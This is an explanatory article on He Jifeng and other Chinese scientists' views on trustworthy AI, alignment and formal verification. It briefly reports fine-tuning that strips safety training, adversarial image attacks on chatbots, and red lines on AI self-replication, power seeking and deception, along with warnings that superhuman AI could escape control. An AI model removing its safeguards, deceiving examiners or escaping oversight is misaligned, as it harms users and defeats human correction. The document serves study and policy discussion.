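# He Jifeng and other senior Chinese scientists on AI safety and alignment

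## From program proofs to trustworthy AI, up to 2022

He Jifeng (何积丰, born in Shanghai in 1943; He is the family name) is a Chinese computer scientist known for his work on mathematical proofs that programs are correct. He Jifeng is also one of several senior scientists in China who speak publicly about AI safety, the prevention of harm from AI systems, and AI alignment, the effort to make such systems act as people intend. Others are Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Bo, a pioneer of AI research at Tsinghua University; Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu; and Mei Hong, a software researcher at Peking University. He Jifeng's background raises a concrete question for this debate: how much of the certainty that mathematics can give about an ordinary program carries over to one that learned its behaviour from data?

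He Jifeng graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in 1965 and began teaching at East China Normal University in Shanghai, where he is still a professor. From 1984 to 1998 he worked at Oxford with Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who had devised the standard notation for program proofs. Their book, *Unifying Theories of Programming*, came out in 1998. After some years at a United Nations University institute in Macau, he moved back to Shanghai in 2005, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him an academician that year.

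An academician (院士) is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and no academic title in China ranks higher. In 2017 the Academy of Sciences elected only 61 Chinese members across all its fields, eleven of them in mathematics and physics. The press treats the title almost as part of the name. The news outlet Yangcheng Pai put "academician" directly after "He Jifeng" in the headline of its report on a speech he gave in October 2026, *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026). An academician's remarks on AI therefore probably get a hearing that an ordinary professor's would not, even when they go well beyond the research that earned the title, which in He's case was on software.

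### How a program proof works

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. The statement of what it must do is the specification. For a simple program the specification has two parts: a precondition, which describes the situations in which someone may run the program, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true when the program has finished. Hoare's notation, the Hoare triple, puts the program between the two:

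{P} C {Q}

This means that if P is true when program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end.

Take a bank that carries out payments with one instruction, balance := balance − amount, where the sign := means "becomes". The bank wants no account to drop below zero, and it allows a payment only if the amount is not negative and the account can cover it. The triple is:

{0 ≤ amount ≤ balance} balance := balance − amount {balance ≥ 0}

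Checking that an account holding 100 ends at 70 after paying out 30 tests only one case. The proof covers every balance and every permitted amount without running the program. It works backwards from the postcondition, balance ≥ 0, by replacing "balance" with the value the instruction is about to give it, balance − amount. This gives balance − amount ≥ 0, or amount ≤ balance. The precondition already includes this condition, which completes the proof.

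The proof did not use the other half of the precondition, 0 ≤ amount. Without that condition the proof still holds, but it also covers a "payment" of −50, which raises a balance of 100 to 150. The new balance still satisfies balance ≥ 0, even though a payment should not add money to the account. To exclude this case, somebody has to think of it and add a second postcondition, that the balance must not rise. The proof then needs 0 ≤ amount.

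Hoare's original triple has a gap of another kind. It covers only runs that finish, so a program stuck in an endless loop satisfies every triple there is. Hoare and He closed the gap by writing termination into the formula. In their book a program is itself a logical formula, a description of everything relevant that an observer could see when a computer runs it. A plain variable stands for a value at the start and a primed one for the value at the end, so that balance is 100 and balance′ is 70. Two further variables record progress: ok is true if the program has started, and ok′ is true if it has finished. Hoare and He then define a "design", written P ⊢ Q, as

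(ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok′ ∧ Q)

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". In words: if the program starts in a situation where P holds, it finishes, and Q holds when it does. If P does not hold, the left side is false, and an implication with a false left side counts as true whatever happens on the right. So if a customer with 100 in the account asks to pay 130, the design permits an overdraft, a crash or an endless loop. Keeping such requests away from the program is somebody else's job.

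Since specifications and programs are formulas of the same kind, "this program meets that specification" is also an implication. Hoare and He call this relation refinement. A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything one could observe of the program. For two designs, this requires two checks. The payment instruction, written as a design, is true ⊢ (balance′ = balance − amount). Its precondition is "true" because a subtraction can always be carried out. The bank's specification is (0 ≤ amount ≤ balance) ⊢ (balance′ ≥ 0).

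- The program must accept every starting situation that the specification covers. It accepts all situations, so this holds.
- From any of those starting situations, whatever the program produces must satisfy the specification's postcondition. If amount ≤ balance and balance′ = balance − amount, then balance′ ≥ 0, so this holds as well.

Implications can be chained, so if the code refines a detailed design and the design refines the specification, the code refines the specification. An engineer can therefore work down from a short specification to the code and prove each step separately, which makes the method usable on longer programs.

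### What the proof leaves out

If the 30 goes to a fraudster, the balance still ends at 70, the postcondition still holds, and the proof is still sound, but the customer has lost the money.

Each theory in Hoare and He's framework begins with an "alphabet", the list of variables that an outsider can observe. Here the alphabet consists of balance, amount and the two ok variables. It does not include the person who receives the money, so no formula written in it can distinguish a grocer from a thief. The bank can add a variable for the payee and require that the payee be on a list of approved accounts, and a programmer can prove that the program meets this requirement. But the guarantee is then only as good as the list, and the proof does not cover whether a clerk was deceived by forged documents or a telephone call into adding a name. Software engineers therefore distinguish verification,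 which means checking that the program meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that the specification captures what people wanted. Proof is a method of verification. It can help with validation mainly by forcing people to write down their assumptions, as the payment of −50 did.

A neural network is also a program, and small ones yield to the same treatment. Here is one with two inputs:

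y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

ReLU, the most familiar building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In this example, the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to find an upper limit for y.

The quickest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(x₂) also lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. A handful of additions thus proves the bound for infinitely many pairs of inputs, which testing could not do.

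The estimate of 2 is also poor. If x₁ is the larger input, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the second is x₂, so y = x₁. If x₂ is larger, the first term is zero and y = x₂. The network returns the larger of its two inputs, so its true maximum is 1. The interval method gets 2 because it maximizes each term separately. The first term equals 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1, so they cannot both equal 1. Replacing x₂ with a range loses this link between the two terms.

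Suppose a safety rule requires y ≤ 1.2. The network satisfies the rule, but the interval bound of 2 is too loose to prove it. The verifier's result is then inconclusive, and the failed proof is not evidence that the network is unsafe. Tighter bounds are possible with more computation. One method divides the range of x₂ into k equal strips and bounds each separately, which lowers the limit to 1 + 1/k, so five strips are enough to prove y ≤ 1.2. Another method keeps the variables in the calculation for longer. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which gives a limit of 1.5 without dividing the range. The exact answer came from splitting the problem into two cases, according to the sign of x₁ − x₂.

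Two cases are easy to check, but thirty ReLUs of uncertain sign can produce about a billion combinations. Splitting the input ranges instead takes no less work. A small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of each one yields 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits. Practical verifiers avoid most of this work with cleverer bounds, but they still have to trade speed against tightness, and this tradeoff gets worse as networks grow.

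Deciding what to prove is a greater difficulty than size, which better algorithms and faster computers can make easier to handle. Some useful properties of an image classifier have exact definitions, for example that no change of less than one per cent in the brightness of any pixel alters the label. That property is defined entirely by the numbers that go into the network and come out of it. "The system acts on human values" has no such definition. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, and nobody has written a formula over strings of text that separates harmless answers from harmful ones. A list of banned words would be easy to check, but it would block a chemistry teacher's safety warning and allow a dangerous recipe phrased in other words. Developers could instead train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the first never gets a bad score. That proof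 would concern only the score, including any mistakes the second network makes. The approved-payee list has the same weakness, but people can read through that list, and nobody can read through a network in the same way. So "acts on human values" is not yet a property that anyone can check by proof, though parts of it may become checkable once somebody finds good definitions for them.

### The proposal of 2017

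He Jifeng carried the word "trustworthy" over from software to AI. Wang Chun (2026), writing in the national newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, dates He Jifeng's proposal of "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能) to 2017. The article, *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* (roughly, "trustworthiness will be AI's next decisive point"), doesn't give the occasion of the proposal or quote anything from that year. It reports, in the present tense, his opinions that AI should not be a black box (a system whose outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot) and that developers should build in safety early with formal methods and alignment techniques. These are his views as of 2026, and the article is not evidence that he held them in the same form in 2017.

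The occasion was probably a meeting in November 2017. *Explainable AI*, a survey by Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the University of Bedfordshire, includes a table of national statements on trustworthy AI. The earliest Chinese entry is session S36 of the Xiangshan Science Conferences, a long-running series of small specialist meetings. The year and term both match Wang Chun's account, but the table does not name He or any other speaker, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The entry's content is a single line, which gives the three main elements of trustworthy AI as "human, information, and physical". Long and colleagues translated the table from a Chinese document, so even that line may not closely match what people said at the meeting.

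The three words look odd in English but make sense in Chinese engineering vocabulary, where the usual term for a "cyber-physical system" is literally an "information-physical system". Such a system joins computers to machinery through sensors and controls, as in a power grid or a self-driving car. Liu and Wang (2020) explain in *Human-cyber-physical systems* how engineers came to add the human element. Early work on cyber-physical systems aimed to reduce human involvement and ignored human knowledge and behaviour. This approach became hard to defend once people and machines had to pass control back and forth, and Liu and Wang cite the two Boeing Max crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 as accidents that problems of this kind can lead to. Both have written with He. Zhiming Liu wrote a book on component software with him in 2007, and Ji Wang was one of his co-authors in 2018. Their article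 came three years after the meeting and is not He's own account, but it is a plausible guide to what the three words meant.

On that reading, the 2017 proposal treated AI as one part of a larger system of people, computers and equipment, all of which has to behave reliably. This is an engineer's idea, and it suits a driverless train better than a chatbot. ChatGPT was still five years away, and He began to discuss the value alignment of large models in his talks only later. The three elements are parts of a system, whereas the three demands he made in 2026, that AI be explainable, verifiable and traceable, are qualities a system should have.

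A review he co-wrote is a better guide to what he meant by "trustworthy" at the time. He, Shan and colleagues (2018), *“可信软件基础研究”重大研究计划结题综述*, is the closing review of a large state research programme on trustworthy software. The journal received the manuscript on 1 February 2018, about three months after the Xiangshan meeting. They call something trustworthy if people can anticipate both its behaviour and its results while it pursues a given goal. Trustworthy software, they write, always behaves as people expect and keeps working when disturbed.

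A proof alone cannot show that software meets this definition. Refinement can show that a program matches its goal, provided that somebody has stated the goal exactly, but "as people expect" covers more than the stated goal. The payment program was correct, yet the customer whose 30 went to a fraudster did not expect that. The research programme also addressed more than proof. He (2024) lists four scientific questions in *The Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software*, a volume he edited on the programme's results: how to construct and verify software, how to measure its trustworthiness, how to keep control of it as it changes, and how to build and evaluate the environment in which it runs. Controlling change is especially difficult with a trained network, since each round of training can alter its behaviour without anyone editing the code.

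He and colleagues recommended, among other things, a new national research programme on the trustworthiness of "intelligent software". This is the strongest evidence from those months that He wanted to extend the older work to AI, but it is limited because eight people signed the review and its definition concerns software in general.

He Jifeng was an early user of the phrase "trustworthy AI" in China, some seventeen months before the European Union's expert group published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. Others used the phrase too, and he was not the first in the world to do so. Long and colleagues date interest in trustworthy AI to the mid-2010s, and by 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA was already funding work on AI that could explain its decisions.

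### The white paper of 2021

The term reached a much larger Chinese audience through the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by CAICT and JD Explore Academy. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a state think tank under the industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy is the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. CAICT released the paper at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2021, as the journalist He Wei reported in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021). MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) called it China's first high-profile white paper on the subject.

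By then the meaning had changed. The preface draws on Xi Jinping's 2018 call for secure, reliable and controllable AI and on principles that the G20 countries adopted in 2019. It treats stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues, and it calls for AI that is controllable, reliable, transparent and explainable, protects privacy, assigns clear responsibility and respects diversity. It keeps predictable and controllable behaviour, which was central to the 2018 definition, but most of its other requirements are duties to the public. The accompanying policy proposals include new laws, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence.

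Some of these duties are much easier to express mathematically than others. Privacy is one of the easier ones, because differential privacy, a technique that CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend, has an exact definition. Adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that the designer chooses. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. An engineer can prove that an algorithm satisfies this definition, in the same sense as one can prove that a balance stays above zero. There is no comparable formula for "respects diversity", and there are several for fairness, which can conflict with one another.

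Long and colleagues cite patent figures from CAICT that show a similar order. As of April 2022, privacy protection accounted for 63 per cent of the patents counted, interpretability for 10 per cent and fairness for 6 per cent. Long and colleagues attribute the low numbers to early-stage research and a lack of well-developed practical cases. The lack of an agreed definition may also contribute, at least for fairness.

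## Large models and value alignment, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sixteen months after the white paper. One system could now draft a contract, explain a rash and write computer code. Engineers can specify some requirements for this work, such as that code must run or that a reply must stay under 200 words, but they cannot specify what makes a good answer to every possible request. The usual Chinese term for such a system is "large model" (大模型), meaning a large neural network trained on broad data.

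### How human feedback trains a model

According to *人工智能大模型* (2023), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, ChatGPT differed from the earlier GPT-3 in its use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training starts with comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual method, the scores determine how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

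probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives about an 82 per cent chance that people choose A. If people choose A only half the time, training moves the two scores closer together. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Without it, the model can produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

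None of this is a proof. The proof of the payment program covered every balance, whereas training from feedback raises a model's average score. If a good answer scores 1 and a dangerous one scores −10, a model that gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 averages 0.9989, and a model that gives none averages 1. The difference is so small that training does little to eliminate the dangerous answers.

Testing gives only limited assurance. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. A service with a million requests a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day. The estimate also doesn't cover requests that people deliberately devise to break the model.

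The effects of safety training can also be easy to undo. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, an autumn 2023 newsletter issue from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes an experiment on openly released models by researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They trained the models further on just 100 malicious examples, using one hour of computing on a single graphics processor. The models then produced harmful content but remained largely useful for other work. Editing the payment program would also void its proof, but an engineer could discover this by rerunning the proof, whereas the only way to find the damage to a language model is to test it again.

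### He Jifeng on privacy and alignment

He Jifeng spoke about trustworthy AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2023, where companies unveiled more than 30 large language models. The English-language press gave him one sentence per article. SHINE's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* quotes him as listing data security, traceability and accountability, a credible network environment, and legal ethics. CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023) paraphrases him with much the same list, but leaves out traceability and adds that people should be able to interpret the models. These are probably two translations of the same remarks.

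Two of the three demands He made in 2026, that AI be explainable and traceable, were therefore already in his talks by mid-2023. Neither article mentions verification, but both are too short for the omission to mean much. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that Chinese work on interpreting the most advanced models lagged behind other research directions, although the number of Chinese papers on the safety of such models had risen from six a month during most of 2023 to nearly 15.

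There is a much fuller record of the talk He Jifeng gave on 7 September 2023 at the Bund Summit, a technology conference in Shanghai. *AI不但改变生活，也为科学研究带来更多可能* (Xu Jinghui, 2023), an article in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, quotes and summarizes the talk in four paragraphs. He Jifeng compared life with large models to being in a dark jungle, where risks lie in ambush everywhere and nobody can see them clearly. He said these models differed from earlier AI because they showed signs of general intelligence and had spread very quickly into every part of work and daily life.

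He described the loss of privacy in more detail than any other danger. It can happen while developers train a model or while people use it, and users may have to give up either their privacy or the service. For example, a patient who wants a chatbot to explain a prescription has to reveal the prescription. Differential privacy can protect the records in a model's training data, but not what the patient types into the chatbot. He added that the ability to generate text makes leaks more varied and privacy harder to protect. For instance, a filter that searches for exact copies of a stored record will probably miss a private fact that the model has reworded.

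English-speaking readers might class most of this as security. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, as Concordia AI points out, so a Chinese speaker can treat data leaks and the loss of control over AI as one subject.

He Jifeng's remedy was alignment, by which he meant that a system's goals agree with human values, so that the system serves its designers' interests and expectations and has no unexpected harmful consequences. He compared AI to the Monkey King, the unruly hero of the novel *Journey to the West*, who wears a metal band around his head that tightens when the monk Tang Seng recites a spell, forcing him to obey. He Jifeng said alignment is that spell and can guarantee that nobody uses the technology however they like.

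"Guarantee" is a strong word for a specialist in proofs to use, because training from feedback does not guarantee alignment. The definition also treats human values and designers' interests as the same. They often coincide, but a company that earns money from advertising may want its chatbot to keep people talking for longer than is good for them. A similar problem arises in the novel when a demon disguises itself as a series of harmless people. The Monkey King sees through the disguise and strikes it down, but the monk is fooled and punishes him with the spell, so the band works as intended while enforcing the monk's mistaken judgement.

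He seems to have had something like this in mind, because he then said that alignment is a test of culture as well as technology. He described two ways of training with feedback. In one, people reward the model's better answers. In the other, developers write explicit principles beforehand and the system does the initial ranking of outputs itself. He concluded that training methods must also align with human values.

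The written principles are a little like a specification and share one of its advantages, that outsiders can read them and object. But a principle such as "prefer the less harmful answer" is too vague to use in a proof, and the system applies the interpretation it has learned.

There is little on record from He about large models in 2024.

### Andrew Yao on conflicts between people

Yao approached the subject by considering conflicts between people. On 10 June 2023 he discussed AI safety with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The English translation of Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) is too rough to rely on for exact wording, but the argument is clear enough. Yao said that people need to solve their own problems before they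 ask how to control AI. He asked how to stop people from building powerful machines to pursue their own goals at the expense of others. He also said that nobody should assume a machine is fair, because its owners may want to change other people's behaviour and can hide that intention behind complicated programs.

A system that perfectly carries out its owner's wishes can still harm everyone else, and better training would only make it more effective. This is a serious problem for any definition of alignment that mentions the designer.

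Even when owners are honest, human feedback is hard to use if people disagree. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, while Bo ranks them B, C, A and Chen ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A reward model trained on equal numbers of all these comparisons gives the three answers the same score, which hides the disagreement. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Yao did not use it in the reported remarks, but it shows why better algorithms alone cannot settle the problem he raised.

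Russell's worry was closer to He's field. An aircraft engineer can explain how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but Russell said developers of large language models do not understand what happens inside the models and cannot connect it to the properties they want. His greatest concern was the apparently unconstrained competition between technology companies. Yao also worried about a race, and thought there was time to agree on how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, before anyone built it.

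A year later, Yao put more emphasis on research. *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a summary by I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute that organised the event, covers his speech of 4 July 2024. Yao said that large models tend to remember private data and that research on protecting users was still at an early stage. He Jifeng had made a similar point at the Bund Summit. Yao also called for alignment methods and ways to evaluate them, and described AI safety governance as a new academic field that urgently needed basic theory.

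One of Yao's examples of such theory was "Provably Safe AGI". The summary does not define the term, but it usually refers to designs in which an AI system may act only after a separate program has checked a proof that the action meets a stated safety condition. In the press and conference reports from these two years, Yao, rather than He Jifeng, connected proof with advanced AI, although He Jifeng had spent his career on proof.

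### Zhang Bo on why systems fail

Zhang Bo, like Yao an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attributes unsafe behaviour to deep learning itself, the use of many-layered neural networks that learn from data. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language essay with translated quotations, describes his three generations of AI. First-generation programs, such as the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, followed rules written by people and were rigid and limited. The second generation learns from data but lacks robustness, controllability and explainability. Zhang expects "third-generation AI", which would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, to resolve these defects.

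A system is robust if it keeps working when its input changes slightly. A much simplified image classifier shows how robustness can fail. The classifier takes the 784 pixels of a small image, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each brightness by 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "this is a seven". Suppose an image scores 0.5, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.784, to −0.284. The classifier no longer identifies a seven, although a person would hardly notice the change. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.03, so ordinary tests with noisy images would miss the weakness.

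Large commercial systems had the same kind of problem. Concordia AI reported a September 2023 study led by Tsinghua professor Zhu Jun. The researchers prepared altered images on models whose workings they could inspect, then tried them on chatbots they could not inspect. The attacks succeeded 22 per cent of the time against Google's Bard, 26 per cent against Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86 per cent against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Zhu co-founded the AI security company RealAI, and Zhang Bo is its chief scientist. Logogram notes that this gives Zhang some incentive to stress the subject, but the attack rates still support his point.

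Adding knowledge in the form of written rules could help a learned system, but this approach has limits. A driving system that has learned road signs from photographs might mistake a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed limit sign. A written rule that stop signs are red octagons could catch the mistake, and engineers can read the rule and reason about it. But the system still needs a learned network to recognise redness and eight corners in the camera image, and an attacker can target that network instead. People also have to write the rules, which is manageable for road signs but much harder for the things a chatbot talks about.

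At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, before ChatGPT, Zhang said people had already lost control of robots while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only once robots were about as intelligent as humans. He distinguished deliberate misuse (滥用) from accidents (误用). He wanted legal constraints and the pressure of public opinion to counter misuse. He also wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision from research to use, and remedial measures prepared in advance to deal with accidents. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons and regarded fraud with faked video or audio as the present danger.

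Zhang also believes that machines need some freedom and initiative to become more intelligent, and so cannot obey people completely. This fits badly with the idea of the Monkey King's headband. If he is right, a perfectly obedient system would also be less capable, and developers would have to decide how much freedom to allow for each use. In these remarks he does not propose a way to measure that. He warned that AI which surpassed human intelligence would escape human control, and he has called for restrictions on such systems and for international cooperation.

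### Zhang Yaqin and the international dialogues

Zhang Yaqin is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) records. AIR is the Institute for AI Industry Research, which he founded at Tsinghua University. An undated text from Tsinghua AIR, written in 2024 to judge by the events it mentions, gives his three categories of risk:

- Information: large models can imitate voices, pictures and video. His example was the American presidential election, in which people had already faked both Biden and Trump.
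- Physical and biological systems: as models move into machines, infrastructure and the human body, bad actors could exploit them or people could lose control of them. Zhang expected this risk to grow exponentially as finance, the military and decision-making came to rely on large models.
- Survival: AI could pose a danger comparable to nuclear weapons or pandemics.

Yao used almost the same categories in his July 2024 speech. The two men had convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

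In their joint statement, which Concordia AI summarised, the scientists wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, submit to outside audits and share their risk assessments. They also asked governments to agree on red lines (behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have) and to shut down any system that crossed one. They said leading developers and governments should spend at least a third of their AI research and development funds on safety or governance.

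Yao and Zhang Yaqin also co-wrote an article with 22 others that autumn, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which asked big technology companies and public funders for the same share. In the 2024 text from Tsinghua AIR, however, Zhang wanted national foundations, research institutions and the companies that build the most advanced models to put 10 per cent of their investment into research on AI risk, including technical work and policy studies.

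The two figures may be closer than they look, because they are shares of different totals. If a company spends 900 million dollars on research and development and 2.1 billion on data centres, a third of its research spending is 300 million, which is also 10 per cent of the 3 billion total. But if "investment" means only research spending, Zhang's proposal comes to 90 million. It is unclear from his text which he meant. Perhaps he thought the lower figure was more realistic when speaking for himself.

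Most of Zhang's other proposals concerned responsibility for AI systems. He thought ordinary models needed little regulation, but that powerful ones such as OpenAI's video generator Sora needed evaluation and limits on where people may use them. He wanted companies to label AI-generated content, and every software agent or robot to have an identifiable responsible party so that people could trace its mistakes. Registration above a capability threshold, he said, should extend to open-source copies and derivatives. He warned that it might be too late for governments to start regulating once engineers had finished the technology, and he rejected the idea, which he said was common among technologists, that regulation should wait until then.

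The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as the local partner. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports 24 signatories to the dialogue's statement, among them Yao, Bengio, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Zhang Yaqin attended and, according to his institute, also signed. The statement sets five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks, and deception.

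The five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* differ a good deal in how precisely anyone could check them. The line on replication forbids a system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". An engineer could write much of the rule on copying as a specification, for example that no copy of the model's files may reach another machine without a signed permission. The line on power seeking forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence, and somebody has to judge what is undue. Deception is even harder to check, because a system that misleads its examiners can make the tests for the other four lines worthless.

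At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the participants discussed enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, lists Yao among those present. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers of the most advanced systems to demonstrate to their national authorities that these systems will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing dialogue. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as with a company seeking approval for an aircraft, though no one can yet prove that a large model will not cross such lines.

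He Jifeng is not among the participants named in accounts of these meetings, but those accounts name only some of the people who took part. Even if he did not attend, that would not show disagreement, since the meetings were small and he could have been absent for many reasons.

The table shows the four scientists' positions at the end of 2024. He Jifeng's entry is based on his remarks from 2023, and Zhang Bo's is based partly on his remarks from 2022.

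| Scientist | Main danger | Proposed remedy | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jifeng | Loss of privacy and unexpected harm from models in use everywhere | Alignment through feedback training; accountable, traceable and interpretable systems | People who design and train models |
| Andrew Yao | Owners who use AI against others; existential threats | Agreement on governance before an arms race; alignment, evaluation and basic theory | Researchers and governments, across borders |
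| Zhang Bo | Fragile and opaque neural networks; deliberate misuse | Third-generation AI; supervision from research to use; legal constraints | Researchers, developers and lawmakers |
| Zhang Yaqin | Fakery, misuse, loss of control and threats to human survival | Registration, labelling, red lines with shutdown, and 10 per cent of investment for risk research | Companies, research funders and governments, from the start |

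## Verification, red lines and human judgement, 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2026 He Jifeng spoke at the World Laureates Forum, a conference of prize-winning scientists, about what students still need to learn when AI can do much of a trained researcher's work. According to Yangcheng Pai, he said that people used to acquire knowledge to produce answers themselves, but that basic knowledge is now their "inner yardstick" (内在标尺) for checking AI's answers. He said that fluent but flawed output easily misleads anyone without such knowledge. He wanted universities to teach students to define problems, verify what AI produces and make moral judgements.

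For verification, He Jifeng recommended fault injection, in which a teacher plants errors in a program and students hunt for them. Software engineers also plant faults to measure how thorough a search was. If a student finds 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80 per cent, and also 4 genuine ones, the program probably had about 5 genuine faults and still has one. The estimate is valid only if planted faults are as hard to find as genuine ones. That may not be true for AI output, because he worried about errors hidden in fluent text, and a teacher would have to plant errors of that kind.

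He Jifeng also said that AI itself must be explainable, verifiable and traceable, and never a black box. He argued that misuse does more damage as AI becomes more capable, so people need safeguards and a way to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Traceability is the least demanding of these requirements. A hospital, for example, can record which version of a model gave a piece of advice, what the doctor asked and who approved the result without knowing anything about the inside of the network.

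The main published reaction is Wang Chun's commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, which the Beijing news site Qianlong and others reprinted. Wang credits He Jifeng with calling for the early use of formal methods and alignment techniques, and with the view that trustworthiness must be part of the whole development process, not just a declaration of principle. Wang's own arguments are that a system built on statistical prediction can never be 100 per cent accurate and that AI may need physical and logical laws as a new foundation.

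### What a proof can cover

The best-known case for basing AI safety on proof is "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), in which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

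Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir. The specification says the water must stay below 10 metres, and according to the world model, the water rises by at most 3 centimetres an hour when the gates are closed. With the water at 9.90 metres, the system proposes to keep the gates closed for three hours. A checking program calculates that the level can reach 9.99 metres at most, and permits the plan. It would reject a plan to keep them closed for four hours, because the level could reach 10.02 metres.

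The checker doesn't use the AI system's internals, so the size of the network doesn't matter. People can verify an action even when they can't explain how the system produced it, which means that two of He Jifeng's demands, verifiability and explainability, do not depend on each other.

The weak point is the figure of 3 centimetres. If a dam upstream breaks, the water rises faster and the proof is worthless. Let ε be the highest chance of a flood that the proof allows if the world model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong. Then

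probability of a flood ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred, and a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it.

A reservoir obeys known physics, but nobody has equations for how a paragraph of medical advice affects its reader, and harm still has no mathematical definition. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, Zeng Yi of Renmin University said his team had catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and that large models so far displayed fewer than 30 of them, as Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) report in *人工智能安全风险凸显*. Such a list can't replace a general definition of harm, because each entry would need its own exact definition before anyone could prove its absence, and the list may be incomplete. Several scholars at the forum thought absolute safety was hard to achieve and wanted to reduce risk as far as possible. *The Singapore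 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a separate research area for specification and validation, under the heading "Defining the system's purpose".

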